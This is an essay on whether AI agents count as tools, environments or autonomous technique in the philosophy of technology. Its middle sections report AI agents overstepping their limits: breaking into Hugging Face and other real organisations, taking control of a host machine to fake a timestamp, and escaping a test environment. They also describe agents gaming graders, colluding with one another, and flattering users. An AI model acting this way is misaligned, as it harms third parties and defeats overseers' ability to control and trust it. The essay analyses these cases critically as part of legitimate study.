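# Whether AI agents fit the philosophy of technology's categories of tool, environment and autonomous technique

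## Three classical views of technology

The philosophy of technology studies what technology is, whether it carries values of its own, and how far people control it. Over the twentieth century, philosophers gave several answers that are hard to reconcile. Some described technology as a set of neutral instruments, others as surroundings that shape the people who grow up in them, and others as a technical order that develops by its own logic, whatever anyone wants.

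Philosophers developed these views with dams, cars, printing presses and television in mind, and AI agents are a newer case. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from someone, then chooses and carries out a series of actions towards it with little step-by-step direction; "agentic AI" means systems of this kind. For example, a system that reads a firm's accounts, works out who owes money, writes to them, reads the replies and decides whom to chase again is an agent, while a chatbot that drafts one reminder letter on request hardly qualifies. The question is whether such a system is something people use, something they live within, or something that acts.

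*Yuval Noah Harari la Davos* (Andreiana, 2026) reports a speech the historian gave at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Harari said that a knife is an instrument because a person decides whether it cuts salad or kills someone, whereas AI is a knife that can decide for itself. The comparison is vivid but a bit hasty. In the same speech he warned that AI would take over everything made of words, including law, religion and schooling, which is mostly a claim about the surroundings people will live in. The speech therefore draws on two categories, and judging whether either fits AI requires definitions with explicit conditions.

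### Feenberg's chart

In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (2003), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg sorted the main positions into a chart based on two questions. The chart, which he drew for a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, is still a useful overview of the field.

| Technology is: | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** (means and ends entirely separate) | Determinism (for example, modernization theory) | Instrumentalism (the liberal faith in progress) |
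| **Value-laden** (the means make up a way of life, ends included) | Substantivism (systems that tie means to ends) | Critical theory (a choice among different systems of means and ends) |

The rows separate views by whether they hold that technology carries values. On the neutral view, a device is a chain of causes and effects, and scientific study will not reveal a purpose in it. Feenberg replies that studying a 1,000-yen note will not reveal what makes it money either, because things can hold value through their place in society.

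The columns distinguish the view that people are free to decide which inventions come next from the view that invention has its own laws, which inventors merely follow. Technology is "autonomous" under the second view, even though people still do the inventing.

Instrumentalism, which most people hold by default, treats technology as a neutral means to ends that people choose. Feenberg illustrates it with the American slogan "guns don't kill people, people do." Determinism also treats technology as neutral but denies that people control it. Technical advance drives history by meeting basic needs and extending human faculties (the car extends the feet, the computer the brain), and societies have to adapt. Marx and the post-war modernization theorists held versions of this view and were usually optimistic about it. Japan's Meiji-era government took an instrumentalist approach when it imported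 Western machinery to serve Eastern goals, but the machinery then seemed to erode the values it was supposed to protect, as a determinist would expect. Feenberg leaves open how much of Japan's distinctiveness survived.

Substantivism agrees with determinism that technology escapes control, and adds that it is not neutral. Here Feenberg compares money with religion. Money fits into almost any way of life, while a religion commits its followers to one and rules out others. Substantivists, of whom the German philosopher Martin Heidegger is the most famous, hold that technology is more like religion: a society that takes it up turns into a society devoted to efficiency and power, whatever it had meant to do. Feenberg, in *Critical Theory of Technology*, gives a homelier illustration. If a meal is a delivery of calories, fast food replaces the family dinner at no loss. If the dinner was also how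 a family reaffirmed that it was one, something has gone, and nobody who bought a burger decided to give it up. (He claims a significant correlation with the decline of the traditional family, and no more than that.)

Critical theory, Feenberg's own position, holds that technology carries values but need not always carry the same ones. Efficiency is common to all technologies, as frames are to the paintings in a museum, but it does not determine which values they embody. People can therefore choose those values through law and pressure on designers. One of Feenberg's examples is email, which skilled users introduced although the internet's designers had not planned for it.

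Feenberg's chart includes his own theory in one of its boxes, and the layout makes that box look like a combination of the best parts of the others. The columns also draw a sharper distinction than his theory does, since Feenberg grants in *Critical Theory of Technology* that the technical order structures the world in a "more or less" autonomous fashion. It seems better to read the columns as the two ends of a scale.

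### Where instrument, environment and autonomous technique sit

An *instrument*, or "tool" in the philosophical sense, serves ends its user chooses and is neutral between those ends. This concept belongs to the instrumentalist view.

Feenberg finds four claims in the ordinary idea that technology is neutral. The first is that technology is indifferent to the ends it serves. The second is that it is indifferent to politics, so a steam turbine works as well under socialism as under capitalism. The third is that it rests on causal truths that hold everywhere, and the fourth is that a single standard, efficiency, measures it everywhere. Only the first is part of the definition of an instrument. An AI agent could run identically in Lagos and Oslo, and get the same score on the same test in both, while still leaning towards some ends over others. It would then be neutral in the other three senses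 but would not fit the definition of an instrument.

*Autonomous technique* is the French thinker Jacques Ellul's idea that technical development follows its own logic of efficiency, which people carry out but do not direct. Ellul's term "technique" covers far more than machinery. The idea is a substantivist one, and Feenberg groups Ellul with Heidegger under that heading.

On the *environment* view, technology is the surroundings that shape what people can do and want, without addressing anyone in particular. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote in 1967 that any new technology tends to create a new environment. He had told a correspondent in 1964 that this was a much better way of putting his slogan "the medium is the message" (both are collected in William Kuhns, *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*). The American critic Neil Postman argued in *Five Things We Need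 to Know About Technological Change* that the printing press changed Europe as a whole, as a drop of red dye colours all the water in a beaker. He also borrowed the Petri dish from biology, defining a medium as "a technology within which a culture grows" (quoted in Strate 2004).

The environment category fits the chart only loosely. Its row is clear enough, since Postman held that every technology has a prejudice, so that to a person with a TV camera everything looks like an image. Its column is harder to determine. Postman called the consequences of technological change often unpredictable and largely irreversible, which suggests the left column, where technology is autonomous. But he ended the talk by urging his audience to keep their eyes open so that they might use technology rather than be used by it, which suggests the right column, where people control it. McLuhan is no easier to place.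 Feenberg quotes his remark that people have become the "sex organs of the machine world" when describing substantivism, yet McLuhan also thought that the arts and sciences could make an environment visible to the people inside it, which would give them at least some chance of changing it.

The idea of technology as environment also overlaps with Ellul's view. *Ellul and Technique* describes technique as the complete milieu in which human beings must live, so Ellul holds both ideas. They are still separate, because "environment" concerns what a technology does to the people who live amid it, while "autonomous technique" concerns what steers its development. For example, a street plan shapes the daily life of everyone in a town even if a planning committee drew every line of it on purpose.

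AI researchers use "tool" and "environment" in other senses, which causes much confusion. A *software tool* is a program, such as a browser or code runner, that an AI agent calls. A *task environment* is everything outside an agent that it senses and acts on, including people. Neither term implies anything about neutrality or culture.

### From technology in general to particular systems

Feenberg's chart classifies views of technology as a whole, so it cannot be applied directly to the question of whether a particular AI agent is an instrument. For example, "autonomous" on the chart describes the path of technical development, while in discussions of AI it describes a running system that acts without someone approving each step. Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. A society with firm democratic control over its technology could decide to build agents that work unsupervised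 for days, and a society without such control could be reshaped by steam turbines, which make no choices.

Accounts of technology can be too general or too specific. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg complains that Heidegger writes so abstractly that he cannot distinguish electricity from atom bombs. He also complains that the sociologists and historians who replaced such theories with case studies of single technologies divided the subject so finely that they lost sight of the philosophical question. AI agents fall somewhere between these extremes. They have enough in common to discuss together, but they differ enough to make a verdict on all of them risky.

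The three categories also apply at different scales. The tool category can be tested on a single system, by asking whether it is indifferent between the ends people give it. Whether agents are an environment depends on how many people live with them and for how long, so the question hardly applies to one agent in one office. Autonomous technique is a claim about the whole course of technological development, so an individual agent could at most be a product of it or something that speeds it up.

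Suppose a clerk tells an AI agent to get the firm's overdue invoices paid by Friday, and the agent threatens a customer with legal action that nobody at the firm approved. A *structural framing* explains AI harms by incentives, institutions and the combined effect of many systems. Under this framing, the relevant facts are that the firm bought the agent because its rivals had one, and that it had let go the two people who used to read letters before they went out. An *agent framing* explains AI harms by what a system was trying to do. In this case, the agent had a deadline, polite letters had produced nothing, and a threat was the next move likely to bring the money in.

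Both explanations could be true of the same letter, but they lead to different fixes. Someone persuaded by the structural explanation will look at staffing, liability and the market for such software, while someone persuaded by the agent explanation will look at which messages the system can send and how it handles a deadline.

### What "breaking the categories" could mean

The claim that AI agents break the old categories might mean that none of the categories fits them. Showing this would require finding a condition in each definition that AI agents fail. They could quite possibly fail to count as instruments, because that definition is demanding. But it would be surprising if widely used agents did not count as an environment, since almost any technology that enough people use will shape what they can do and want.

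AI agents probably fit several of these categories at once, as older technologies do. Feenberg describes the car in his lecture as an extension of the feet, while Postman says in his talk that it poisoned the air and choked the cities. Ellul, in *The Technological System*, uses it as a case where the mere possibility of a faster engine makes the public demand one. Nobody concluded from this that the categories had failed. A driver, a city and an industry stand in different relations to the car, and each category describes one of them. Overlap would be a problem only if two categories gave conflicting answers to the same question, such as who chose the goal of a particular action.

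The most consequential claim is that the chart's axes change meaning when applied to AI agents. The rows concern whether technology is neutral, and the case for neutrality began from the premise that studying a device will never reveal anything like a purpose in it. That premise holds for a hammer, but it has to be checked for a system that keeps adjusting its behaviour until the invoices are paid, and the answer may differ from one system to the next. The columns concern whether people control technology, which used to be a single question about the direction of its development. With an AI agent, someone also has to ask whether anyone controls it while it is running. If this is right, an agent could belong in one column by the old question and in the other by the new one. Showing this would require a third axis or a second chart.

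A possible further category is the *actor*, an artefact whose own goal-directed behaviour one must cite to explain what happened. Harari's knife that decides for itself roughly fits this description. To be worth adding, the category should explain or predict something that the old ones do not.

The older views can be tested against history, at least in part. If technology is neutral, as instrumentalism holds, the same machines should be able to serve very different ends. Japan and the Soviet Union both imported Western technology for goals of their own, and in Feenberg's reading both ended up close to the civilization they meant to surpass. He counts this against instrumentalism but does not call it a refutation, since a defender can say that ordinary citizens simply preferred prosperity to tradition or ideology.

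The invoice agent suggests what a comparable commitment might look like for the actor category. A simple mailing program stops if it loses access to email, but a system that adjusts its behaviour to serve a goal may try the telephone or a different contact at the customer's office. Somebody who knew the goal could have predicted that without knowing anything about the code. An instrumentalist can reasonably reply that a thermostat also works harder when someone opens a window, and that thermostats do not call for a new branch of philosophy. The prediction must therefore cover behaviour that a thermostat-style explanation would miss, and how much adjustment that takes is a matter of degree.

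The standard covers explanation and does not settle what the law should do. Gândul's *Cel mai tulburător discurs de la Davos* reports that Harari also urged world leaders to decide whether AI should have legal personality before it is decided for them. Legislatures made companies legal persons because it was useful, without a theory of what a company wants. They could do the same for AI agents, or refuse, even if every agent turned out to be an instrument.

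## How an AI agent gets from an instruction to an action

In the invoice example, the clerk wrote one sentence on Monday morning and never mentioned lawyers, and the company that trained the model had never heard of the firm. By Thursday, a customer was reading a letter that threatened legal action. Judging whether the agent served an end that its user chose requires knowing what determined each choice between the clerk's sentence and the letter.

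### The loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, so it cannot, for example, post a letter it has written. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a *harness*, which is ordinary code that wraps around the model. The harness assembles the model's input and reads its reply. If the reply contains a request to use a software tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle of reasoning, acting and observing continues without a person steering each round.

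The model keeps nothing between calls. When the agent appears to remember on Wednesday what a customer said on Tuesday, the harness has added Tuesday's record to the model's input.

The invoice agent's cycle might go like this. The model writes a plan to find the unpaid invoices and then email each customer. It calls the accounts program, which returns forty invoices, twelve of them with no email address, so it revises the plan and looks for phone numbers. Replies come in, some customers pay, and by Thursday one large debt remains. The table shows what determined each step.

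| Step | Fixed by the user | Fixed by the developer's training | Settled during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The goal and the deadline | How the model interprets a loose phrase like "get them paid" | Whether a promise to pay is good enough |
| Plan | Usually nothing | Habits of breaking work into parts | The order of work and the intermediate aims |
| Call to a software tool | Which programs and accounts the agent can reach | Skill with such programs, and how readily the model asks first | Which program to call, and the wording of each letter |
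| Reading the result | Nothing, since replies come from outside | Whether the model treats text in a reply as information or as an order | Whether "we'll look into it" counts as progress |
| Revised plan | Nothing, unless the clerk steps in | How readily the model persists or escalates | That a threat comes next |
| Stop | The deadline, perhaps a spending limit | How readily the model reports failure | When the job counts as finished |

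The last column means only that neither the clerk nor the developer specified the answer, and that the answer depended on what turned up during the run. It doesn't imply a small decision-maker inside the machine. The trained model, the text it is given and a little randomness in how it picks words together produce the outcome, so a second run on the same Monday might not send a threat.

The table also simplifies who the user is. Somebody else, often a third company, writes the harness and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before the clerk's sentence. Whoever writes them decides whether a letter goes out at once or waits for a person to approve it.

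Most of what an agent settles is far less dramatic than a legal threat. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, give the example of a coding agent that adds a feature to a program. In doing so it also determines how long the feature keeps people's data, whether personal details end up in the logs, and whether a blind user's screen reader can cope with the new page. A developer then approves the whole change, and nobody may have made those choices deliberately. (They also warn that "agentic AI" is a technical label, while philosophers usually tie agency to intention. Whether the loop amounts to agency in that sense is a later question.)

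### Where sub-goals come from

A *sub-goal* is an intermediate aim that a system adopts on the way to the goal it was given. Most sub-goals are routine. For example, an agent asked to email a customer needs an address, so finding the address becomes a sub-goal. Programmers do not have to anticipate this, because the model can work out what a goal requires the way it works out anything else, by writing out the next step.

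An agent may form new sub-goals when the ordinary route to completing its task is blocked. OpenAI found several cases when reviewing its training records from 2026. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files and the agent had no internet access. The agent kept working for a long time, and getting online became a goal in itself, though the attempt failed. Four days later another agent, which lacked a file for a biology task, left a note in a shared storage system asking other agents to upload the file. OpenAI's technical report describes this note as an early step towards the events of July.

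Each move in these cases follows sensibly from the one before. A person who had lost access to a file would also look for another way in, then ask around. The difficulty is that training rewarded moves like these. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when its work passes a check, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. One agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a time stamp showing a particular minute, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received the reward. Because the check covered the time stamp, the reward reinforced every step that had led to it, including taking control of the machine.

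OpenAI found that probing of this kind became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the model behind the July attack. The last two columns of the table therefore overlap, because a sub-goal that a system chooses for itself in one attempt can become a trained habit over many attempts. Training can also fix behaviour that the developer never intended. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to seek more access. The company admits that the line between intended and unintended behaviour is hard to draw, since it often wants a capable agent to find a shortcut.

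### Measuring how far a goal explains behaviour

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal explains a system's behaviour and the behaviour adjusts to serve that goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical measure of it. The measure builds on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's method of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The paper defines a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps predict what the system does.

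The calculation begins with a candidate goal, written as a function $U$ that scores outcomes. One then imagines a system that pursues $U$ with some degree of strictness $\beta$ and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice between $n$ options, the score is

$$\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log_2 \pi_{\beta}(a) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the real system's way of choosing, $a$ is the option it takes, and $\pi_{\beta}(a)$ is the probability that the imagined system would take the same one. The second term is what a blind guess would achieve. The score is therefore the improvement over guessing, in bits, at whichever strictness fits best.

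Suppose the invoice agent has four possible moves, one much better for getting the money than the other three, which are equally useless. It scores 2 bits if it always takes the best move, and about 0.2 bits if it takes the best move half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest. An agent that chooses at random scores zero. So does any system whose choices cannot affect the goal, such as a cockerel that crows at dawn when the goal is to make the sun rise.

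A thermostat scores above zero on this measure. It has two options, on and off, and the goal of a steady temperature predicts its choices perfectly, which gives 1 bit per decision. This fits the instrumentalist's reply that thermostats adjust to serve goals too. On this measure, an AI agent differs from a thermostat in the number of options it has and the length of its sequence of decisions. One weakness of the measure is that somebody has to propose the candidate goal. "Get the invoices paid" and "make the clerk believe the invoices are paid" predict the same letters all week, until a situation comes up in which they predict different actions.

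In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues tested how much of their ability language models use to pursue a given goal. The tasks involved gathering information about blocks, working out a good combination and carrying out a building plan. The researchers tested these parts separately to estimate how well each model should do on the whole task, then compared that estimate with its actual performance. Most models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of their own abilities, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. The models dated from early 2025, and some of their successors have had nearly the opposite problem.

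METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, was at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

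Time horizons measure the length of task a model can complete, not its agency. A payroll program can replace weeks of clerical work without choosing anything. Time horizons are still relevant to agency because a longer task usually takes more rounds of the loop, which leaves more decisions to the system.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 several hundred OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. The main accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a technical report. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

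OpenAI wanted to find out how well its models could hack, so it switched off some safeguards. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a *flag*, a string of data that proves the break-in. The instructions made clear that no other route would count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents.

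ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended flaw cannot be exploited in 30–40% of the tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave a message that other agents could see, and asked for ideas. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent coordinated it by sending out hundreds of assignments. From 11 July about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running commands on the company's servers and copying some private data.

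Many of the agents had worked out their flags early on by a forbidden route. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would go through their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so they could have submitted their flags and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and broke into Hugging Face partly in the hope of learning how it worked.

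The two reports differ slightly on the agents' motives. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver, while METR puts more weight on curiosity about the grader. METR had an AI classifier label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The labels overlap and METR did not check them closely, so they hardly settle which motive mattered more. On either account, the agents put getting a pass mark ahead of doing the exercise OpenAI had set them.

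METR's evidence suggests that the agents often knew they were out of bounds, although Fortune (2026) suggested in July that they might not have regarded the work as cheating. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and METR scanned a small sample of these *chains of thought* for signs of such awareness. Agents in the sample often acknowledged that what they were doing was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back, and one refused to join. Another, in OpenAI's account, reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. A fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

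That exchange shows a source of sub-goals that the invoice example lacks. METR sampled 30 agents' runs and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the single coordinator. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. Under MacDermott and colleagues' definition, the goal "pass my own task" would predict this behaviour poorly, and "help the group beat the grader" would predict it much better. No user or developer had set that second goal. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating through improvised channels grew out of training on authorised teamwork, which is plausible, since such cooperation had already appeared in training and earned rewards there.

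The message board and the break-in are beyond dispute, but the counts of motives are rough. The investigators could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Also, a chain of thought is text that a model produces before it acts, and it may not give the full cause of the action.

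### Anthropic's tests, and how often this happens

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

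Anthropic says the tests were misconfigured, which puts at least part of the cause in the task environment. OpenAI's agents had instructions that ruled out what they did, and many of them recognised this. A model in a misconfigured hacking test may be carrying out the assigned task on the wrong target. If the model took its target for a mock-up, its goal explains why it attacked, and the configuration explains why it attacked that organisation. But if the model carried on after signs appeared that the organisation was real, the case is much closer to the one at Hugging Face.

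Disclosed incidents don't show how often such things happen, because companies disclose the runs that went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 14%, even if the runs were independent. Such a rate also depends on the tasks and the harness as much as on the model. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often agents on ExploitGym tasks compromise systems outside their remit. In preliminary experiments, this tendency fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the harness and system prompt from its public products instead of the sparse ones it uses for research.

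## AI agents as instruments

OpenAI's agents trespassed far less in the harness of its public products. Anyone who regards AI agents as instruments can cite this as support, since a chainsaw's safety also depends on who set it up. But employees also behave differently under different managers, so this dependence doesn't show that agents are instruments. Distinguishing instruments from employees requires conditions that a hammer meets and an employee doesn't.

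### Three conditions

Two conditions come straight out of the definition of an instrument, and a third keeps people from slipping in:

1. The ends come from the user.
2. The thing is indifferent between the ends that users bring to it.
3. Its results are traceable to the user's direction.

The definition does not mention traceability, so that condition needs some defence. A patient decides that she wants her appendix out, and a good surgeon will operate on anyone, whatever their character. The surgeon therefore meets the other two conditions, but he isn't the patient's instrument, because nothing in her instructions explains why he cut where he did. Traceability separates using a thing from asking someone to do something. It does not require that the user foresaw the result. If a hammer slips and breaks a window, the break can be traced to the swing or to an identifiable defect, such as a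 loose head.

| | Ends come from the user | Indifferent between ends | Results traceable to the user's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes, within what its shape allows | Yes, through the swing |
| Aircraft autopilot | Yes, the pilot sets height and heading | Yes, within safety limits that engineers fixed | Yes, through a control rule that engineers wrote beforehand |
| AI agent | The main goal does, but some sub-goals may not | Only partly, since training makes it readier to pursue some ends than others | Only partly: the clerk's instruction explains why a letter went out, but not why it contained a threat |

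An aircraft's autopilot works for hours without anyone approving its adjustments, yet it still counts as an instrument, because anyone who had the control rule, the pilot's settings and the wind speed could work out what the aircraft would do. Running unattended therefore does not set AI agents apart. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt contrasts language models as "copilots" with AI agents as "autopilots". The comparison gets the direction of change right but understates its size, because an AI agent can be given a loosely specified goal and left to decide what would satisfy it, while an aircraft's autopilot is not left to choose the destination.

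### The case for calling them tools

One argument for treating AI agents as tools is that they lack most of what makes a person an agent. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025), an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, responds to Harari's claim on *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan considers three views of AI, as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool. She rejects the first because a full agent acts with forethought and intention, monitors itself and reflects on what it is doing, and current machines do none of this. She rejects the second because collaboration needs parties of similar standing, and concludes that AI is a tool.

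The last step doesn't follow, because something that falls short of full agency still has to meet the conditions for an instrument. Yeast has no forethought either. A baker's yeast is arguably a tool, but the wild yeast that spoils a barrel of wine is neither a tool nor an agent. Margaryan also mostly recommends that AI *should* stay under human control, which doesn't show that it does. Her warning that people may come to depend on the logic these tools encode is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tools are neutral between ends.

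In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) give the position a stronger basis. They call AI systems "intelligent tools". There is a precedent in Aristotle, who imagined tools that could finish their work on command or by perceiving in advance what to do, such as shuttles that wove cloth by themselves, and still called them tools. Ober and Tasioulas's main reason is that AI reasons only about means. It looks for a way to reach its goal but cannot consider whether there are ethical reasons against pursuing that goal, as people can, though not always reliably. If that is right, an AI system's ends always come from outside it.

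Ober and Tasioulas limit their claim that AI systems are tools to the systems of 2024 and their near successors, and they don't rule out something different later. They also grant that AI systems can produce outcomes that neither designers nor deployers fully control or predict. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because it gives up a good deal of traceability. They also raise Aristotle's view of slavery as a caution against their own position. Aristotle held that some people were slaves by nature, able to carry out complicated tasks towards a master's goal but unable to judge the goal. This is uncomfortably close to how Ober and Tasioulas describe AI. Aristotle was wrong about these people, and the use of slaves as tools was no evidence for his view. Ober and Tasioulas conclude that nobody should build machines with human-level reason, since it would be immoral to use them as tools.

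In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave (2025) argues that AI systems look like more than tools to people who lack practical knowledge of them. He imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. At first the pictures differ from what the painter wanted, and more so when the order is complex. With practice the painter learns which commands to give and what to expect, until the robot is one more device, like the brush. A visitor who sees the robot moving about insists that it made the picture, but on Holtgrave's view the visitor lacks the painter's practical knowledge. Likewise, if someone burns their hair trying to dry it with a toaster, the toaster's agency does not explain the result.

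He answers two obvious objections well. A photographer can master a camera without knowing the physics, so a large AI model can be a tool even though nobody fully understands what happens inside it. A person who throws dice intends a random result and is still the only one acting, and the same holds for someone whose prompt gives different results each time. Following Heidegger, he adds that a hammer is a tool because of its place among nails, boards and walls, whatever its other properties, and that AI has such a place wherever people have worked out what it is for.

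The Heideggerian point proves less than it seems to, as Holtgrave partly admits, because a labourer on a building site also has a place among the nails and boards but is still an agent. Holtgrave replies that if the building fell down, the employer's poor grasp of how to use labourers would be an implausible explanation, whereas poor handling does explain an AI system's failures. But this assumes that AI is more like a toaster than a labourer, which is the point in dispute.

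It also matters what practical knowledge of an AI agent consists of. Suppose the clerk has used the invoice agent for a few months. He has learned to write "no legal threats", to avoid hard deadlines, and to say that an unpaid invoice is an acceptable outcome. His skill is largely knowledge of what the system will do to reach a goal when polite methods fail. A photographer never has to tell a camera which ways of getting the picture are off limits. For art programs that turn one prompt into one image, which Holtgrave mostly has in mind, I suspect that people do talk less about agency as they learn more about the system. For a system that works unsupervised for days, they may express what they learn in terms of agency.

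Holtgrave could answer that the clerk's knowledge is still incomplete, and that a real expert would not need such language. But the staff who ran the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in worked for the company that had trained the models. If even they count as ignorant, any surprising behaviour can be explained as a gap in someone's knowledge, and it becomes hard to say what evidence could go against the tool view.

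### The argument from borrowed goals

Another defence does not depend on how much anyone knows. It grants that agents form sub-goals and denies that this matters:

1. Whatever an AI agent aims at along the way is a sub-goal, which it adopts because of the goal it is working towards.
2. A sub-goal means nothing apart from the goal it serves. Finding a customer's phone number has no point unless someone wants to reach the customer.
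3. Human beings set the goal at the end of the chain.

On the instrumental view, an AI agent has no ends of its own, so it is an instrument of the people who set its goal.

The same argument applies to the clerk. The firm's owner told him to get the invoices paid, and he looks up phone numbers only for that purpose, so the premises fit him about as well as they fit the software. Yet if he threatens a customer with a lawsuit, the owner's order does not explain the threat, and the owner would want him to account for it. Knowing where a goal came from does not tell us who controlled the steps towards it. At best, the argument shows that AI agents get their ends from the user, which does not settle the question of traceability.

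A clerk also pursues an assigned end, but he has others behind it. He wants his wages, he wants to go home at five, and he would rather not humiliate an elderly customer. One can distinguish him from an AI agent by arguing that the agent has no ends beyond its assigned goal. This may well be a real difference, but the argument no longer depends on the agent's goal being borrowed. It depends on the agent having no other goals, which is a claim about how particular systems behave, and the evidence on it is mixed.

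Some of the best-known incidents fit the view that AI agents are instruments. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and suggests that a screwdriver able to plan its way out of the toolbox is no longer just a tool. But o1 broke out to finish the job it had been given. Its goal came entirely from people, although nobody was directing its steps.

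Other cases put pressure on the premises themselves. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), describes agents that coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, and the Hugging Face attack is the clearest instance. There is also the problem that training can turn a rewarded sub-goal into a habit, which then shows up on jobs where it serves no one. A defender can move the human origin back a stage and say that the developer chose the rewards. That is true, but an instrument serves its *user's* ends, and the clerk chose none of OpenAI's rewards. If any human cause further back will do, then a person's ambitions are borrowed as well, from parents and teachers. (Whether a system could mean anything by goals it got entirely from people is a question about minds, and the control of an invoice letter doesn't hang on it.)

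### Refusals and neutrality

If the clerk asks the agent to forge a letter from a court, it may well refuse, because developers train models to turn down certain kinds of request. A hammer has no comparable restriction. A system that helps with some ends but not others seems to fail the condition of indifference outright.

The usual reply is that ordinary tools also restrict how they can be used. Guns have safety catches, medicine bottles have child-resistant caps, and many photocopiers will not copy banknotes. People don't regard such a photocopier as a moral agent. Its manufacturer ruled out one use, and the machine remains neutral for all others.

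Blocking some uses does not by itself set an AI model apart from ordinary tools. The closest comparison is a photocopier that blocks the copying of banknotes, because it responds to what is on the page. But the photocopier stops whenever it detects a printed pattern, regardless of who is using it or why, whereas an AI model's refusals depend on what the request seems to be for. The model might explain how to open a locked door to someone who has lost a key, then decline the same question from someone who has just mentioned an ex-wife's new address. An engineer could list the photocopier's blocked uses in advance, but nobody could do the same for the model. Its developer has instead built in a rough ability to tell ends apart, which a tool indifferent between ends would not have.

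Refusals also bear on Ober and Tasioulas's claim that AI cannot stand back from a goal. They can reply that a machine can simulate a virtue without having it, as a bomb-disposal robot does something brave without having courage. That may be true, but a system that reliably behaves as if some ends were off limits is still not neutral between ends, whatever happens inside it.

Dispositions that don't show up as refusals may matter more than those that do. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the Montreal non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, points to flattery. Companies reward models for answers that users approve of, which can teach a model to seek approval. When a clerk asks whether his plan for the invoices is good, he wants both to hear the truth and to feel pleased with himself. A model trained this way leans towards pleasing him, and unlike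 a refusal, this leaning is not visible to him.

None of this makes the agent an actor. Feenberg's chart puts technologies that carry values in the bottom row, where his critical theory already covers devices whose makers built their priorities in. Refusals are good evidence that AI agents aren't neutral, but weak evidence that they have values of their own, since the developer's values explain the refusals well enough.

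### Using and delegating

Employees have come up repeatedly here because people hand work to them more than they use them. Kolt's analysis starts from this difference. With a text or image generator, he argues, a person decides whether to use it, picks the model and gives it a narrow task, so the person stays largely in control. He calls AI agents "not mere tools, but *actors*", meaning that they can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. He sets philosophical questions about agency aside, so he means less by "actors" than the definition given earlier does.

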